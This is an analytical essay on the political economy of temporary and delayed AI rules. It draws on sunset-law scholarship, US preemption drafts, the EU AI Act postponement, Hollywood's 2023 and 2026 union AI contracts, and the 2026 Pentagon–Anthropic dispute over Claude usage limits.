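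Moving the expiry date from the third year to the fifth matters only because the sixtieth member may change in the meantime. If AI companies become important enough to the economy to move that member from 5 to 2, the strictest law that can replace an expired one falls from 8 to 4. If the old law instead stays in force until someone replaces it, the companies gain nothing when the date arrives.

### Temporary laws as a way to learn

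Gersen nevertheless recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about such risks at first, and people often overreact to a danger that is vivid or recent. A temporary law postpones the long-term decision until legislators know more and the alarm has faded. Koremenos gives a similar explanation for why states put end dates in treaties. Gersen also cites Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for at most two years at a time. Hamilton thought the repeated votes would make legislators justify the army in public and give the opposition a chance to warn people about it.

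Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also defends temporary laws as a way to regulate new technology. She distinguishes a sunset clause, which ends a law unless an evaluation justifies keeping it, from experimental legislation, which applies a new rule to a limited group or area so that legislators can compare results with those elsewhere. A legislature could, for example, require outside testing of AI models used in hospitals and see whether the tests found faults that the companies had missed. But AI changes so quickly that the models evaluated in a three-year trial might be out of use by the time it ended.

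Legislators learn from a temporary law only if they look at the evidence. Gersen concedes that they may consider a measure less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses harm the political process and tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and recommends a presumption against such clauses.

From 1976 onwards, about half of American states passed laws that would close agencies or end regulations unless a periodic review justified keeping them. Gersen reports that the idea soon fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

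More recent statistical work, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is more favourable. It finds the most consistent gains where agencies, not just individual rules, face expiry, though the gains vary a lot between states. They depend on a credible threat of expiry and on legislators actively choosing to renew. The study measures economic effects, not how often reviews close agencies. Its main condition, a credible threat of expiry, is a problem for AI rules because it also gives AI companies leverage over the renewal.

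### Repeated lobbying

Kysar's earlier article, *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), argues that expiring tax provisions encourage repeated lobbying. A business that benefits from one has to return to Congress before each deadline, and legislators can collect donations and favours every time. *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* (Viswanathan, 2007) similarly finds that uncertainty about renewal lets legislators extract money from lobbyists. For instance, Congress introduced a research tax credit in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

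Gersen's arithmetic shows what a lobby might spend on an exemption from an AI rule. Suppose the exemption is worth $10 million a year to a company, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. A permanent exemption is then worth $100 million today, and a three-year one $27.1 million. If the company expected to buy a renewal every three years forever, the original exemption and all its renewals would together still be worth $100 million today. The company would spend no more overall, but some of the money would go to whoever held office at each renewal, which gives legislators a reason to keep the exemption temporary.

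AI changes this calculation because it may make the exemption more valuable. If the exemption was worth $40 million a year by the first renewal, the company could reasonably spend up to $108 million to secure the next three years. A union or consumer group opposing the exemption would have no similar growth in income. The company could spend the same money to block the renewal of a rule it disliked.

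### Guns and surveillance

In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted by 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one, and the ban lapsed that September. With 47 votes in the Senate, opponents could hardly have repealed a permanent ban, so the ban would very probably have survived without an expiry date. In 2022 the House narrowly passed a new ban, but the Senate never voted on it.

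With surveillance laws, the government was the side that needed renewals. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave it several new powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Gersen recounts that Congress extended them for a few months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. Congress gave others a new expiry date, and critics used one of these deadlines in 2015 to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020. Both chambers voted for some form of renewal that spring, but never for the same text.

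The most recent deadline concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. More than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this information, according to government figures cited in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). In April 2026, legislators who wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages limited Congress to a ten-day extension, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026).

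On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of the surveillance authority by 218 votes to 198, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Many who opposed the extension strongly supported the programme itself. Democrats refused to extend it unless President Trump reversed his choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting intelligence chief. A few hours after the vote, Trump announced that he would nominate someone else for the permanent post. A deadline can therefore give leverage to people whose main complaint is unrelated to the law, and a party that relies on a temporary AI law could lose it in a dispute over an appointment.

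Section 702 expired in June, but the surveillance continued. In March, a special court had approved the programme for a year, and existing orders let agencies keep collecting data until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Before the lapse, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, had warned that no court had tested whether such orders could outlast the law. Another member worried that communications companies would stop cooperating if they lost their protection from lawsuits.

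Because collection continued, the government had much less to lose from the lapse than the expiry date suggested. The court orders also moved the more important deadline into a new Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the new majority to favour reform. Himes and other supporters of the programme therefore want to renew it before the new members arrive, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes any renewal without major reforms, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

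| Law | Side that needed a renewal | What happened at the deadline | What applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | Supporters of gun control | Lapsed in 2004 | No federal ban |
| Patriot Act powers | Security agencies | Mostly renewed in 2006; the rest lapsed in 2020 | Narrower, older powers, except in existing investigations |
| Section 702 | Security agencies | Lapsed in June 2026 | Collection continues until March 2027 |

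These three cases are prominent, so they don't show how often laws lapse. But they fit the simple legislature fairly well. In each case, people who could not have repealed the law were able to stop or delay its renewal, and how much they gained depended on what applied afterwards.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

An expiry date can help the declining party if it applies to something the rising party wants. AI companies have long asked Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Some senators tried to save the ban by linking it to broadband funding and then by negotiating a five-year version. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

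If the ban had passed, the states would have regained their powers in 2035. By then they would have faced much larger companies, whose business practices and customers' habits had developed for ten years without state rules. The companies would have had to win renewal to keep the ban in place, but after so long a term they might have done so easily.

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for votes for a new version (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, members of both parties released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The draft exempts laws about how people use or deploy AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). States could therefore still limit deployment, but they would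 largely lose the power to limit capabilities.

The three-year term is a real concession to the states, because they could regulate AI development again if Congress did nothing in the third year. To prevent that, the companies would need a new majority in Congress. But they would have had three years of fast AI progress in which to strengthen their position. The states' position would also depend heavily on whether their old laws came back into force automatically. If they did, California could immediately enforce any law it had not repealed, but a state that had waited to legislate would first have to pass a law.

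Opponents mostly objected to preemption itself. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The sponsors answered that the federal government could set standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers better than states could. Preemption would also make it harder for legislators to learn in the way Ranchordás recommends, because they can compare different rules only while states are free to adopt them.

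Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that by September Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of majority in Congress, though a federal standard could follow. Companies that want preemption may now have to accept a federal rule to get it.

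### How delay can help AI companies

A legislature can also weaken a rule by postponing its start. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU has since moved the start to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

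The Commission first wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the later dates as a deadline. Companies help write those standards, so they would have had some influence over when their own duties began. Fixed dates avoid this problem.

Delay can help the rising party even more than an expiry date. Suppose we compare three versions of an AI rule over four years. AI companies grow more influential, so after two years they have a 50% chance of winning a repeal or a further postponement. Supporters of an expired rule have only a 30% chance of getting it renewed.

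| Version of the rule | Years 1 and 2 | Chance of being in force in years 3 and 4 | Expected years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts now, no expiry date | In force | 50% | 3 |
| Starts now, expires after two years | In force | 30% | 2.6 |
| Starts after two years | Not in force | 50% | 1 |

The probabilities are invented, but the postponed rule does badly because it gives up the years in which its supporters are strongest and still leaves them to defend it later. If AI is more dangerous in the last two years, those years should count for more, but each would have to count five times as much as an early year for the postponed rule to do as well as the rule with an expiry date.

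A delay can also have permanent effects. The AI Act generally covers high-risk systems that were on the market before its duties start only if their makers later change the design significantly. A delay therefore gives companies time to sell more systems, many of which may never have to meet those duties.

There is a reasonable case for some delays. A small company can't easily comply with a duty if nobody has said what compliance involves, and a rule that fails in its first months may lose public support. But legislators learn less about a rule by waiting than by trying it. A legislature unsure about the standards could start with the duties that don't depend on them, such as keeping records and reporting serious accidents.

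### Whether AI rules should expire

Gersen's argument for temporary laws seems to fit AI well, because the risks are new and early rules will contain mistakes. The argument is weaker if the regulated companies gain power before the renewal. Legislators will know more about AI in three years, but they may be less free to act on that knowledge if their districts depend on data centres or ministries run on the companies' models.

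Supporters may have to accept an expiry date to get any law at all. If 57 members of the simple legislature would vote for a permanent rule and 61 for a three-year one, the temporary rule is clearly better than nothing. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. For example, AI companies that had hired testing teams might keep them. But they might never hire those teams if they expected the rule to lapse, and *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) gives such expectations as much weight as the renewal itself.

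The best argument against permanent AI rules is that they go out of date. A law may cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers may then learn to build equally capable models with less. Fixed fines, such as the June draft's maximum of $1 million a day, also matter less as companies grow. In the simple legislature, a law that began at 8 might in practice fall to 3, and the companies could keep it there by blocking every update.

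Supporters could then be better off if the law expired, because a moderate sixtieth member would accept a new law at 8 but would update the existing one only to 7. This small gain requires supporters to control the agenda and keep that member's support. If they lose either, they do much worse, so letting the law expire is a poor gamble for a side that expects to grow weaker.

A safer design is to require regular reviews while keeping the old law in force until legislators replace it. Legislators would still get the new information that Gersen wants them to have, and the companies could not win by preventing a vote. Some updates could be automatic. For example, fines could be a percentage of revenue, and a regulator could revise the computing threshold every year.

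The rules that apply after a law expires could also be stricter than the law itself. If a rule on testing expired, companies might lose permission to release new models until the legislature acted, so they would have to seek renewal. Congress tried something similar in 2011, when it scheduled spending cuts so crude that both parties were supposed to prefer a deal. They failed to reach one, and the cuts began in 2013. A ban on releasing new AI models would be far more disruptive, and legislators might repeal it under pressure. The threat would be more credible if the stricter rules were unpleasant for the companies but tolerable for everyone else, such as a higher fee for each release.

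## Hollywood's AI terms in 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors bargained over AI with the same employers in 2023 and 2026, which makes their contracts the closest thing to a direct test of the theory. The employers, the major studios and streaming services, negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA for 118. The strikes overlapped and together disrupted production for 191 days. Neither union struck in 2026.

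The studios accepted somewhat tighter AI limits in 2026 than in 2023. If better AI had already weakened the unions, we might have expected looser ones. But the unions also accepted smaller pay rises than in 2023 and gave up the right to strike for an extra year.

### The 2023 terms

The writers' 2023 contract mostly protected their pay and credits. A studio could not count AI-generated text as a writer's work, so it could not use such text to reduce someone's fee or credit. It could not force writers to use AI, and it had to tell writers when material it gave them was AI-generated. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

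The actors' contract distinguished digital replicas, which copy a real performer, from synthetic performers, which resemble no identifiable person. Studios needed consent for most uses of a replica. If they made one for a production, they had to pay the actor for the days of work it replaced. To use a synthetic performer, they only had to notify the union and bargain. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) reports that some members thought these protections too weak and that union leaders gave interviews defending them during the ratification vote.

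### What the unions kept, gained and failed to get

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 | Result for the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by AI | No credit for AI, and studios can't force writers to use it | Same | Kept |
| Scripts and performances licensed to train AI | No duty to tell the unions | Notice of some licences, and talks on request | Small gain |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Value test, strict schedule, higher possible damages | Gain |
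| Fee for using synthetic performers | None | None | Refused |
| Replicas made without scanning the actor | Open to dispute | Same rules as for scanned replicas | Gap closed |
| Replicas the studio did not make itself | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | A day's pay as the minimum, plus payments for reuse | Gain |
| AI dubbing into other languages | No consent needed | Consent, if filming starts in July 2027 or later | Delayed gain |
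| Actors' replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent | Gain |

The writers did not have to win their 2023 AI protections again, because the 2026 agreement (WGA, 2026) keeps every provision of the old contract that it does not amend. The two sides did have to expressly renew the contract's sunset clauses, which cover matters such as showing television episodes in cinemas. If the AI protections had also been sunset clauses, the studios could have asked for something in return for renewing them.

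Several of the actors' gains repaired weaknesses in the 2023 text. Studios can now build a replica from the footage they shoot for a film, without scanning anyone. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the new contract makes clear that the usual rules on consent and pay still apply to these replicas. Studios can also use a replica to alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what was "scripted". A studio could have tried to stretch that rule by writing a new script afterwards, so the 2026 text counts only a script that the actor received by the last day of filming the scene. These repairs are good evidence for short contracts, since the union waited less than three years for them and will have to wait four for the next ones.

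Under another change, a studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the buyer agrees in writing to follow the same rules and the union approves the buyer's finances. This makes it harder for studios to avoid the contract's rules by moving replicas to a company that never signed it.

The dubbing rule shows how a delayed start can reduce what actors gain. A studio that starts filming in June 2027 can use AI to dub the actors into other languages without asking them, even if it does the dubbing in 2029. Films often take a year or more to reach cinemas, so many actors may see little benefit until the second half of the contract.

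The training clause requires a studio to notify the unions only when an outside company pays it for the right to train a publicly available commercial AI system on scripts or performances. The unions can then ask to discuss payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to any. The clause doesn't require notice when a studio trains its own model on its own films, although the writers can ask about such projects at meetings that the contract allows them to request twice a year. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Look for New Labor Contract In a Radically Changed Hollywood* reported before the talks that studios were developing such models, and that studio insiders expected resistance to paying actors for training because training alone brings in no direct revenue.

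### A value test instead of a fee

The actors' main demand on AI was a fee for using synthetic performers. A studio that cast one would pay a fund for performers the amount a union actor would have earned. People called this the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress that the company Particle6 unveiled in 2025. SAG-AFTRA already had a similar rule in its contract for commercials, and its contract with record labels requires the same streaming royalties for a synthetic voice as for a human one.

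The studios refused the fee. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources said it was a non-starter because the studios had no established use of synthetic performers to regulate. A fee on something a studio never does costs it nothing, so the studios presumably valued the freedom to use synthetic performers later. They may also have feared that any fee would become the starting point for a higher one in 2030.

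The 2026 contract instead makes studios prove the "significant additional value" of a synthetic performer. If a studio and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages higher than a human actor's pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. He told France 24 that the rules fell short of a complete ban but were "a very strong disincentive" (*Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026).

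An invented example shows how strong it might be. A role would pay a human actor $100,000, while a synthetic performer would cost the studio $20,000. The proposed fee would raise the synthetic performer's cost to $120,000, eliminating the saving. Without the fee, the studio would save $80,000 but risk damages of, say, $200,000. It should expect to lose money if it thinks the chance of having to pay them is above 40%. At 20%, it should expect to come out $40,000 ahead.

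The first few rulings will therefore matter a great deal, because studios will learn from them how large the risk is. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty itself deters studios, and it probably does deter a studio considering its first synthetic performer. But rulings in the studios' favour would weaken that deterrent, whereas a fee would deter them equally however arbitrators read the contract. The delay will also deter some productions more than others, because a television series with a fixed start date can hardly spare a month, while a film company that plans years ahead can begin the process early.

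To pass the value test, the studio has to show that a synthetic performer adds value compared with a real actor, both in person and as a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland says that replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same things. Synthetic performers might pass the test more often as AI improves, but the comparison with replicas stays equally demanding if replicas improve as fast. The clause may therefore remain effective longer than a fixed technical standard would.

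The comparison protects actors' income and consent better than it protects their work on set, since a studio can satisfy it by using a replica. The contract says that replication may count as human performance under this rule. The rule could benefit actors whom studios want to copy but may do little for extras whom nobody needs to copy.

Whatever arbitrators decide, the contract also helps the union by requiring studios to announce each planned use of a synthetic performer in advance. The union will therefore know much more about studios' plans by 2030. The entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman told TheWrap that discussing real projects could lay the groundwork for more concrete rules in the next contract.

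### How three years became four

The studios originally wanted five-year contracts, according to reports in January 2026. Studio sources told TheWrap that the companies wanted no more strikes that decade. Some projects the studios had approved for 2023 never recovered from the delay, because actors or locations were no longer available. In return for longer contracts, the studios were prepared to put record sums into the unions' health plans. Insiders on both sides thought a longer contract would probably also need a way to discuss AI more often.

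The writers' agreement lists the four-year term as "Producers' Proposal No. 1". The WGA expects the deal to bring its health fund at least $321 million in extra contributions over the four years. The companies will provide $280 million of this in new money, and most of the rest comes from a parental leave fund that had collected more than it needed. The guild's previous push for health money, in 2017, brought in an estimated $66 million over three years. The new money came with a smaller first-year pay rise of 1.5%, higher premiums and stricter eligibility rules.

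The actors also got money. The studios will raise their contributions to the pension and health plans by 1% each, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. They will also pay more when films and shows move to streaming services. SAG-AFTRA's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026), confirms that the employers proposed the extra year and that the union agreed only once the employers had made it worthwhile. Neither union published a price for the fourth year alone, so we can't tell how much of the money the unions would have got under a three-year contract.

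In theory the unions, as the side losing bargaining power, should have been the ones asking for a longer contract. They may have doubted that the AI terms would still cover what studios were doing with AI by the fourth year. They may also have hoped that production would recover and strengthen them before AI weakened them. And a union that privately welcomed a long contract would still have demanded something in return once it saw how much the studios wanted one. The studios may have cared more about avoiding a strike than about any leverage they would gain from AI before 2030.

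### What the unions can do before 2030

The actors' agreement has long contained a no-strike clause. In the version Stand-In Central (2023) quoted that May, the union promises that during the contract "it will not call or engage in a strike affecting motion picture production". The Animation Guild (2017), which represents animation artists and writers, lists similar clauses in the writers', directors' and film crews' contracts. Its own clause lets members strike if a studio defies an arbitration award, which gives studios a further reason to obey the arbitrator. The ratification report *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* confirms that screen actors still can't strike over synthetic performers before their contract ends.

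The writers also cannot reopen their AI terms on their own. Their contract lets either side give notice of new negotiations 60 to 90 days before it expires, between 31 January and 2 March 2030. The AI clause entitles the writers to meetings and information but not to new terms. The more frequent discussions that insiders had predicted therefore happen without the threat of a strike.

Yet the same contract contains a precise trigger clause for pensions. In the third quarter of 2027, an actuary will project the pension plan's finances for the next ten years. If the plan looks likely to fall out of the "Green Zone", the official category for healthy plans, the guild alone can decide to move up to half a percentage point from the next pay rise into pensions. It gets the same choice a year later. So the two sides know how to write a trigger that specifies who judges, by what measure and by when.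 This one was easy to agree on because the money comes out of the writers' own pay rises and the studios pay almost nothing. A trigger that tightened the AI rules would require the studios to give something up, and it would also need a measure as widely accepted as the actuary's.

The actors have a weak reopener for one new format. If a studio starts making "verticals" (very short dramas for phones) on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to negotiate terms for them. If the talks fail, the union can publish advice to members on what to ask for individually. That is better than no advice, but each actor still has to bargain alone.

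Actors normally cannot strike until their contract ends, which may make the ban on using replicas during a strike hard to enforce. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA told members that once the previous contract had ended, the union could no longer take new disputes under that contract to arbitration without a separate agreement. If the same is true in 2030, the union may have to enforce the ban through the courts or the federal labour board, which could take longer than the strike. US law generally requires employers to keep most existing terms in place until the two sides reach a deal or a deadlock, so the AI rules would not lapse immediately. But the union would lose the quick and expensive arbitration that is meant to deter studios from breaking them.

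### The argument over four years

The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposes the union's leadership and called the deal a sellout, described the four-year term as its most significant concession. It argued that the extra year matters because the studios are in the middle of a major technological change. Less hostile critics made the same point about the pace of AI, and some members warned that the studios could use AI performers with little constraint. Before the talks, a TechRadar article had suggested that even a three-year cycle was too slow for AI.

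Crabtree-Ireland and Sean Astin, the union's president, defended the four-year contract in an interview with the *Hollywood Reporter*. Crabtree-Ireland said a four-year term had required AI provisions that "left us confident our members would be well cared for", as quoted in Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026). He also pointed to the money for pensions and residuals, the payments actors receive when their work is shown again. He denied that four years would become the norm, and said the union had started talks early to have enough time and had not felt pressured. Astin called the progress on residuals an important leap, but said members still did not fully share in what their work earns.

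The critics and the leaders disagree mainly about whether arbitration can replace the threat of a strike. Arbitration is probably the better tool when a studio wants to use a synthetic performer in one film, because no union would shut down Hollywood over one role. It is much less useful against a practice that nobody foresaw and the contract doesn't restrict, because an arbitrator can only apply the contract, while a strike can win a new rule. The repairs in the 2026 text suggest that such gaps are common. The critics are therefore right that the extra year is a real disadvantage, even if the value test works as the union hopes.

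Members approved the contract by 91.42% to 8.58%, though only 19.25% of those eligible voted. In 2023, about 78% voted in favour on a turnout of 38%. As a share of eligible members, opponents fell from about 8% to less than 2%, and supporters fell from about 30% to 18%. Members may have been content, resigned or less interested without a strike to settle. They also had to accept or reject the whole package, so the vote is poor evidence of what they thought about the AI terms. On the national board, which voted 89% in favour, the few dissenters objected to merging the union's two pension funds.

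### Did AI cause the result?

The unions did clearly worse on pay than in 2023. Actors' minimum rates will rise by 3% a year, or 12.6% over four years. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) raised most of them by 7%, 4% and 3.5%, or 15.2% over three years. But TheWrap describes 3% as the usual rise, and the 2023 contract followed a long strike and a period of high inflation. The 2026 figure looks more like a return to normal than a sign that AI had weakened the actors' bargaining position.

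It is also doubtful that AI had yet improved the studios' fallback in a strike very much, although it had changed what both sides expected of the future. Crabtree-Ireland said generative AI tools had advanced a great deal since 2023, but some AI experts told TheWrap early in 2026 that the technology still could not produce a synthetic performer good enough for a Hollywood film. If the actors had walked out that summer, the studios would have relied largely on old films, foreign productions and unscripted shows, as they did in 2023.

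The drop in production is a more convincing reason for the unions' caution. Shooting days in Los Angeles County fell 46.5% between 2022 and 2025. Some of that work moved elsewhere, so the figure overstates the industry's overall decline, but many local members had less work and had already spent their savings during the 2023 strikes. In bargaining theory terms, their fallback had worsened for reasons other than AI.

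Health costs explain much of the writers' decision to accept a fourth contract year. The WGA says that its plan's in-network costs have risen by 13% a year since 2019, while there were fewer jobs to generate contributions. With its health fund in trouble, the union had good reason to trade an extra year for money. Health costs are a weaker explanation for why the actors also accepted four years, because their plan was in better shape, according to a studio insider.

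The order of the talks may have pushed the actors toward a four-year contract. They negotiated from 9 February to 15 March, then paused while the studios turned to the writers, who agreed to four years in early April. The actors resumed on 27 April and had a deal on 2 May, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). By then it would have been awkward to insist on three years, because the actors' contract would have expired in 2029, when the writers were still bound not to strike. With four years each, the two contracts expire within two months of each other in 2030, as they did in 2023, so the unions can again pressure the studios together.

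Both sides were also tired of strikes. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative studio agreement* suggested that the memory of 2023 had made everyone wary of brinkmanship, which might explain why the actors settled so far ahead of their deadline. Fatigue among members weakens a union, but the studios had lost billions of dollars in 2023 and were willing to pay to avoid another strike. Crabtree-Ireland gave a friendlier account, saying that the strikes had reset the relationship and the studios arrived with a different attitude. If the memory of 2023 did win the unions better terms in 2026, its effect may fade by 2030.

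The other contracts of 2026 are a further test of whether AI determined contract length, because they involve the same studios but jobs that AI threatens to different degrees. In October, SAG-AFTRA members ratified four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). AI can imitate a voice much more easily than it can carry a leading role on screen, so if AI had determined the length of these contracts, we might expect the voice actors' term to differ from the screen actors'. The directors' union, the DGA, also has a new agreement, which took effect on 1 July after talks mainly about jobs, AI and health care.

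Writers, screen actors and voice actors all agreed to four-year contracts, which suggests an industry-wide cause. Most likely, the studios made a longer period of "labor peace" their first priority with every union. They may have wanted that peace partly so that they could develop AI without a strike over it. Their representatives talked about strikes and cancelled projects instead, but they probably wouldn't have told the unions if AI had been the reason.

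## AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon and with Microsoft

Hollywood's unions had to wait for their contracts to expire before they could change the AI terms, but within months of signing a two-year agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. OpenAI and Microsoft also rewrote a long-term deal years before it was due to end and removed a clause that tied Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technical progress.

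### The limits Anthropic would not drop

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The Claude Gov policy allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

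Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. But a deployed Claude model doesn't improve, so the Pentagon can get a better one only by replacing it with a newly trained model. Anthropic's leverage therefore came mostly from models it had not yet delivered.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

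The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing partly about who decides on uses that nobody has foreseen. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could adopt a new form of AI surveillance as soon as it became possible, and Anthropic could not object until Congress or a court had forbidden it. Anthropic's terms would ban such surveillance even if Congress and the courts never did.

The Pentagon also reasonably worried that Anthropic could refuse a request in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A supplier with that power has the most leverage during an operation, when a refusal would do the customer the most harm. This would be an extreme form of hold-up. The two sides could have agreed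 to let the military make an exception at once and justify it afterwards, but Anthropic would then have learned of any misuse too late to prevent it.

### The February ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

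Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Negotiations continued even so. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

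### Was Anthropic the declining party?

Anthropic may have been losing leverage because its rivals had caught up. OpenAI, Google and xAI had each signed a similar agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. OpenAI completed a deal for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). DW reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

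In the other reading, the Pentagon was losing leverage because it had come to rely on Claude. It could not remove the model in a day, so it needed a phase-out. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban, including to identify targets. Michael later said that it would have been irresponsible to rely on only one company, according to The Commercial Dispatch, which suggests that the Pentagon had felt dependent.

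Both readings can be right, because they describe different periods. The Pentagon needed Claude for the next few months but could expect to need it much less within a year. Anthropic's bargaining power was therefore high in February but likely to fall over the length of the contract. A new Claude model well ahead of its rivals could reverse that decline. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it despite the dispute.

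Anthropic made little use of its short-term leverage. It could not switch off the models it had already delivered, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The offer supported Anthropic's claim that it was not trying to control military decisions, but it also made it easier for the Pentagon to walk away. In his order, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

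### Powers outside the contract

An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. Hegseth's threats went further because they would have changed what each side had without a deal. The Defense Production Act would have given the Pentagon Claude anyway. The supply chain label and the ban on contractors took away Anthropic business unrelated to the disputed contract. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, pointed out that the first threat treated the company as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger. Both still pressured Anthropic to sign.

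Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. A hypothetical supplier might value its limits on military use at $500 million. If it refuses to drop them, it stands to lose a $200 million contract and perhaps another $2 billion in other business.

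| What the government can do if the supplier refuses | Chance that courts restore the other business | Supplier's expected loss | Supplier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop buying | – | $200 million | Keep the limits |
| Stop buying and cut off other business | 0% | $2.2 billion | Drop the limits |
| Stop buying and cut off other business | 50% | $1.2 billion | Drop the limits |
| Stop buying and cut off other business | 90% | $400 million | Keep the limits |

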